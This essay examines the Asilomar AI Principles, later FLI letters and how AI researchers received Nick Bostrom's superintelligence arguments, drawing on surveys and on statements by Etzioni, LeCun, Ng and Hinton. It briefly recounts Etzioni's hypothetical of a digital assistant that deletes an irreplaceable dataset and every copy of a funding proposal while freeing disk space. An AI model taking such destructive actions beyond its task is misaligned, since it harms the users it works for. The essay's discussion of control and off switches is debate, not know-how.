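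Principle 19, on capability, advises people to "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". This is weaker than Bostrom's own claim that minds far beyond ours are possible and could be extremely powerful. Even so, the computer scientist Dan Weld told the Future of Life Institute that the principle bothered him, though he agreed with it as a scientist. He thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he was much more worried about job losses and about terrorists reprogramming AI systems.

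Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, defended principle 19 by comparing it to cryptography, where researchers plan for the worst case. He argued that people who prepare for maximally capable AI will still be in great shape if they turn out to be wrong. But this does not answer Weld's worry that the preparation would take attention away from other things.

Under Principle 20, on importance, advanced AI "could represent a profound change" for life on Earth, and people should plan for it with matching care and resources. In San Juan, Bostrom had called the transition to machine intelligence a "pivotal event", without the "could". Signers could also support the principle for their own reasons. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a law professor, said she supported it because AI would bring profound change even before it was "advanced".

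Principle 21, on risks, is closest to Bostrom's way of reasoning. It requires efforts to reduce risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact, which is their probability multiplied by the harm they would do. The principle gives no estimate of either, so someone who thought the chance of catastrophe was close to zero could accept the principle and do very little.

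Lin, who had signed, objected to this principle in particular. In Stanford CIS's *Can We Properly Prepare For The Risks Of Superintelligent AI?*, he imagines a catastrophe that would affect everyone but has only a 0.000001 per cent chance of happening, and warns that such large harms "break the formula every time". Whether they do depends on whether we count future people. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss in Lin's example is 80 lives, which hardly overwhelms other concerns. If we also count 100 trillion possible future people, it is a million lives. Bostrom does count future people, so the objection applies to him more than to the principle, which doesn't mention them. The objection also has little force against anyone who thinks the probability is several per cent.

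Principle 22, on self-improvement, calls for "strict safety and control measures" on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could lead to a rapid increase in quality or quantity. It describes the intelligence explosion as a possibility. The principle is firmer than anything in the 2015 letter, but it covers only systems designed for that purpose. A system built for general research or programming could also reach what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point at which it becomes the main source of its own improvement.

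### Hibbard's objection

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had been a guest in San Juan, but FLI did not invite him to Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he explains why he would not sign.

Two of the principles require transparency, but only about the causes of harm and AI in court decisions. Hibbard thought this far too narrow. He argued that many actions of advanced AI will be too subtle for people to notice, and he particularly worried about persuasion by machines that children grow up talking to. The principles are also ambiguous, because people disagree about values and what makes a society healthy. Unless the public knows what AI systems are for and how they work, it has to trust "technology elites" to settle these questions fairly. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and means of every advanced system.

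One objection is that publishing the means would help people build dangerous AI. Hibbard replied that secrecy also protects wrongdoing by respectable companies, as when Volkswagen hid its emissions-test cheating in software. He thought governments could detect secret AI projects by their use of computing power and electricity and their need for data. He also cited Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, who had said that data protects a company from its competitors, while better algorithms put it ahead by only a year or so.

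Bostrom's talk three weeks earlier contains a possible answer. Hibbard treats a year's advantage as too small to matter, but Bostrom hoped for a lead of just a few months, so a year would be plenty for him. If making the system safe requires that time, publishing the algorithms could eliminate it. This doesn't rule out the other half of Hibbard's demand. Bostrom listed openness about values and safety measures separately from openness about source code and science, and a developer could disclose what a system is for without explaining how to build it.

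### From principles to a prohibition

FLI's later letters went much further than the principles. In March 2023, FLI called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter has 31,810 signatures, according to the institute's *FLI Open Letters*, but the laboratories did not pause.

In 2017 FLI set out the purposes for which people should develop superintelligence. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* instead calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement now has 134,015 signatures, by FLI's count.

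Whether Bostrom signed either letter is unconfirmed. A missing signature would not prove he opposed them, since people leave letters unsigned for many reasons, and his own statements are better evidence of his views.

In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence and an interview that November, Bostrom favours short, targeted pauses for safety work and warns against indefinite delay. He took a similar position at Asilomar, where he wanted the leader to slow down for a few months during the transition to superintelligence. The 2023 letter asked every laboratory to stop well before that point. The 2025 statement is harder to reconcile with his position because its prohibition has conditions for ending it but no deadline, so it would continue indefinitely if scientists never agreed.

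The model in Bostrom's paper includes only people alive now, which makes delay look worse. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. As a rough calculation, if a safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths and a failed one would kill everybody, a one-year pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of failure by at least about 0.75 percentage points, counting only lives saved among people now alive. A few months of testing on a finished system might well achieve that, but the tenth year of a general ban might not.

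If we instead count everyone who might ever live, a year's delay loses only a tiny fraction of what is at stake, and a long pause is worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly. Bostrom took that perspective in his San Juan slides, where he appealed to humanity's "cosmic endowment". The paper therefore does not settle what he would recommend once future generations are included. It also does not mean that he has become less worried about AI, since he says that his view of the risks has not changed.

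## Did the letters raise Bostrom's standing among AI researchers?

AI researchers paid far more attention to Bostrom's subject after January 2015 than before. It is less clear that their opinion of Bostrom himself improved, and several of the best-known signers of the 2015 letter continued to reject his conclusions. Neither taking up safety work nor rejecting his conclusions shows whether a researcher respected him.

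### A wider hearing

Before the Puerto Rico conference, few mainstream computer scientists engaged with the risks of advanced AI. GiveWell began an inquiry into the subject by trying to find out why, but paused it when it learned of the conference. It later wrote that the field had paid these risks little attention before the letter, apart from some discussions that GiveWell found unconvincing.

Two years later, Bart Selman found "much more agreement" about safety than in Puerto Rico and called the progress "very dramatic" (Conn 2017, *Bart Selman Interview*). He was particularly pleased with the technical research at the workshop for FLI's grant winners. Selman knew the earlier scepticism at first hand, having co-chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–09. But he had also helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, and the people he was describing in 2017 were FLI's guests. These ties weaken his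 account as evidence about the wider field, and the same problem affects Max Tegmark's recollection that people at the conference were ready to listen.

The 300 or so applications for FLI's grants show interest beyond the conference's guests, though researchers apply for money for many reasons. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University, won a grant with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong to study how AI could make ethical decisions, such as what a self-driving car should do when any action is likely to hurt someone. But in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2016) wrote that AI researchers did not know how to deal usefully with superintelligence, which was Bostrom's part of the subject.

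### Respect for Bostrom

Bostrom's most important ally in the field was Stuart Russell. Khatchadourian calls him one of Bostrom's "most vocal supporters in A.I." and quotes him as saying that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that the problems Bostrom raised were not real. Russell's support predated the letters. He used Bostrom's paperclip argument in a conversation with GiveWell in February 2014, months before *Superintelligence* came out.

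Russell also received some of the credit that might have gone to Bostrom. Selman, who did not mention Bostrom, thought Russell was probably the first to make AI researchers notice value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human values.

Bostrom's talk at AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix in February 2016 was a better test of his reputation, because the audience was mostly computer scientists and FLI had not chosen them. Conitzer, who was there, thought Bostrom more controversial than any other speaker in recent memory. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave him credibility he did not deserve. Others called for an open mind, but Conitzer saw none of them endorse Bostrom's ideas. He assumed that most people shrugged and went back to their research.

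Three signatories of the 2015 letter criticized or questioned the talk. When it ended, Moshe Vardi of Rice University said it was as if people had responded to the discovery of DNA's structure by thinking only about how to abuse it. On a panel afterwards, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI drew supportive laughs when he said the talk contained no data, though he granted that the subject made this unavoidable. Tom Dietterich, AAAI's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea.

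Conitzer is only one witness, and nobody counted the complaints. But he held an FLI grant and wanted his colleagues to join the debate, so he had little reason to exaggerate their hostility, which he attributed to the field's history. AI researchers had repeatedly promised too much and lost funding and respect, so they had learned to avoid anything that looked like hype. They had also seen programmers beat human champions at chess with special-purpose techniques that solved little else, so they did not see each new success as a step towards general intelligence. A proposal about funding irritated them too. During the Phoenix conference, someone at another scientific meeting suggested spending 10 per cent of the AI research budget on AI's effects on society.

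Still, AAAI had invited Bostrom to speak, and some of its most prominent members answered him in public. That was a kind of recognition, though much of what they said was critical.

### Signers who rejected his conclusions

GiveWell was unsure whether the signers of the 2015 letter meant to support research on losing control of AI, but argued that their signatures were a reason for concern either way. If they did, experts were taking the problem seriously, and if they didn't, people well placed to examine the danger had signed without engaging with it. This argument leaves out signers who had thought about the danger and dismissed it.

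Etzioni had published his view a month before the letter. UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes him as objecting that the dystopian vision of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He thought an AI would no more start pursuing its own purposes than a calculator would start making its own calculations. His later lecture *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (2017) gives the example of AlphaGo, which can beat a champion at Go but cannot decide to play another game. A computer virus is dangerous because it spreads by itself, although it is not intelligent.

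This objection to Bostrom is weak, because his paperclip factory does harm by pursuing a purpose people gave it, not one it chose. In the same lecture, Etzioni told a similar story about a digital assistant that is told to free up space on his hard drive and deletes a dataset that took years to assemble and every copy of a funding proposal. He thought machines would need common sense to avoid such harm. He also wanted every AI system to have an "impregnable" off switch, and he wanted AI's applications to be regulated, but not research.

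His stronger argument was that people had different time scales in mind, which he told Khatchadourian explained much of the disagreement. In a 2016 Scientific American interview, *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he agreed that AI could doom humanity within a thousand years, but did not want this to distract people from jobs and weapons. To show how distant that danger was, he described a $50,000 contest to write software that could take an eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams entered, and none scored above 60 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. Three years later, his own institute's program scored over 90 per cent on similar questions.

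Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, thought normal engineering would prevent a disaster. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes a half-joking post in which LeCun compared a robot that could take over the world to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. He thought engineers would have to make many stupid mistakes at once to build one. In City A.M.'s *Phew! Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat*, he says people "would have to be very stupid to let that happen" and disagrees with those who think people would have to be very smart to prevent it.

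LeCun and Bostrom disagree mainly about whether engineers would notice a mistake in time: LeCun expects they would, while Bostrom thinks competent engineers could give a system a harmless-looking goal and then be unable to correct the mistake. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, said that LeCun was partly arguing with positions nobody held. Bostrom also thought the danger was probably decades away, and he was not worried about malevolent machines.

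In 2023, LeCun still dismissed the fear that AI poses an existential threat. Mogg's *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* reports that he called the fear "preposterously ridiculous" and pointed out that a data centre would have an off switch. The research agenda attached to the 2015 letter he signed includes the problem of building a system that does not resist being switched off.

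Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, is not among the letter's prominent signers. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars when "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". Fortune (2016) reports that he did not mind other people starting committees to study the question, but did not want to be on one.

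The comparison works only if the problem will develop slowly. A colony on Mars would take generations to become crowded, and the colonists would see it happening. Bostrom fears that the time between human-level AI and superintelligence could be very short. If it is long, Ng has a good point, because people who can study the first human-level systems will be much better placed to do the work.

### Etzioni's survey of AAAI Fellows

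In March 2016, AAAI sent a one-question anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for sustained contributions to AI. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows (41 per cent) replied. The numbers of Fellows below are calculated from the percentages.

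| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, as evidence that few experts believe AI threatens humanity. He reasoned that more than 25 years is "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he counted 92.5 per cent of the Fellows as agreeing with him.

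One of those Fellows was Russell, who had ticked "more than 25 years" and was very worried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale who later ran a research centre at FHI, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat, and that a catastrophe more than 25 years away can still be worth preventing, as with climate change. They also quoted Bostrom's statement in *Superintelligence* that his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being near. Bostrom had also written that the median dates in his own poll gave too little weight to late arrival.

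Dafoe and Russell were right that the two surveys agree. Someone with the median views of the most-cited authors in Bostrom's poll would have chosen "more than 25 years" in the 2016 survey. Three quarters of the Fellows also expected superintelligence to arrive eventually.

Their evidence that researchers were worried is weaker than they suggested. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited authors in Bostrom's poll saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would have a bad or extremely bad effect. Only 29 of those authors had replied, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people. The figure also combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are "on balance bad", which could include mass unemployment.

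Etzioni's survey is good evidence that leading researchers thought superintelligence was distant, but it doesn't show whether they feared it. He also misdescribed the question to *Scientific American*, saying he had asked when a computer would be "as smart as people are in the broad sense". The survey used Bostrom's definition, which is more demanding, and the Fellows might have given earlier dates for the question Etzioni described.

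Etzioni's article did not help Bostrom's reputation. It quoted an anonymous Fellow who called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and compared him to Donald Trump. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reproduces the comment. Etzioni later apologised to Bostrom for quoting it, and Bostrom accepted.

### Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, signed the 2015 letter too. He and Bostrom spoke that year at the Royal Society in London, to an audience that included many leading AI researchers. According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom tried to reassure them that he was no Luddite by saying it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. When a listener objected that people could not contain an advanced AI, Bostrom said he was a little frustrated that some people thought the problem hopeless, others thought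 it would solve itself, and both groups concluded that they need not do anything.

After the talks, Hinton told Bostrom that he did not expect such an AI before 2070 and was "in the camp that is hopeless". He thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, and Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton replied that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

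Hinton therefore already shared one of Bostrom's main fears in 2015, and he carried on with his work. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and said he no longer believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away. He had changed his estimate because of the progress of large language models, which had nothing to do with Bostrom or FLI's letters.

He signed a statement that month calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He had not signed FLI's pause letter in March, but he signed its 2025 statement on superintelligence. In late 2024 he estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years.

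Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, also began to warn of catastrophe in 2023. All three had signed the 2015 letter, but by then Hinton and Bengio were warning that AI could cause human extinction and LeCun was ridiculing the idea. Their signatures had been a poor guide to their later views.

### Other causes of the change

Bostrom's subject might have reached AI researchers without the letters. *Superintelligence* was already a bestseller. Elon Musk had promoted it, warning that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", Bill Gates recommended it, and Stephen Hawking expressed similar concerns.

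This publicity may have done some harm to Bostrom's standing among researchers. Conitzer wrote that they were tired of seeing a picture from *The Terminator* beside every other news article about AI, and that most of the warnings came from people outside the field. Khatchadourian thought Bostrom's book had helped polarise the debate, which made it difficult for researchers to take a middle position in public.

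Progress in deep learning better explains why researchers changed their minds. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that machines would need at least twenty more years to describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio said the system did not understand what it saw. But Russell told Khatchadourian that almost everyone he had talked to in the field had seen unexpected progress. Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, said that 25 years earlier he had felt there were "gaping holes" in what researchers knew how to build, but that he no longer felt that way.

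These surprises would have happened without a conference or a letter. The letter probably made it easier to express concern, because a researcher could now point to the heads of the field's main societies and companies. We can't measure how much it added, because the book, the celebrities' comments, the letter and the technical advances all came within about a year of one another.

### Researchers' views since 2017

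Surveys show growing support for safety research but no matching rise in pessimism. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent saw a one in twenty chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly. Nearly half wanted more safety research, and 11 per cent thought the field already gave it too much priority. In the largest survey, in autumn 2023, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was still one in twenty, but about 70 per cent wanted more safety research.

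That is what one would expect if researchers had begun to take the subject seriously but few had accepted Bostrom's conclusions. But researchers who put the chance of a catastrophe at one in twenty are not dismissing it, and many respondents gave higher figures. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in 2023 saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey had 2,778 respondents, only about 15 per cent of the people invited, so researchers who worry about AI may be overrepresented.

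A smaller survey gives some idea of how far Bostrom's own ideas have spread. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about safety. While 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's name for the idea that the same intermediate steps are useful for most goals. Most of the experts therefore shared the concern without knowing this term from his best-known argument for it, though some may have known the idea without the name.

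These surveys were about AI, not Bostrom, and his professional position has weakened for other reasons. In January 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996, an episode that lost him goodwill even among people who shared his worries about AI. In April 2024 Oxford closed FHI, the institute that had been his academic base.
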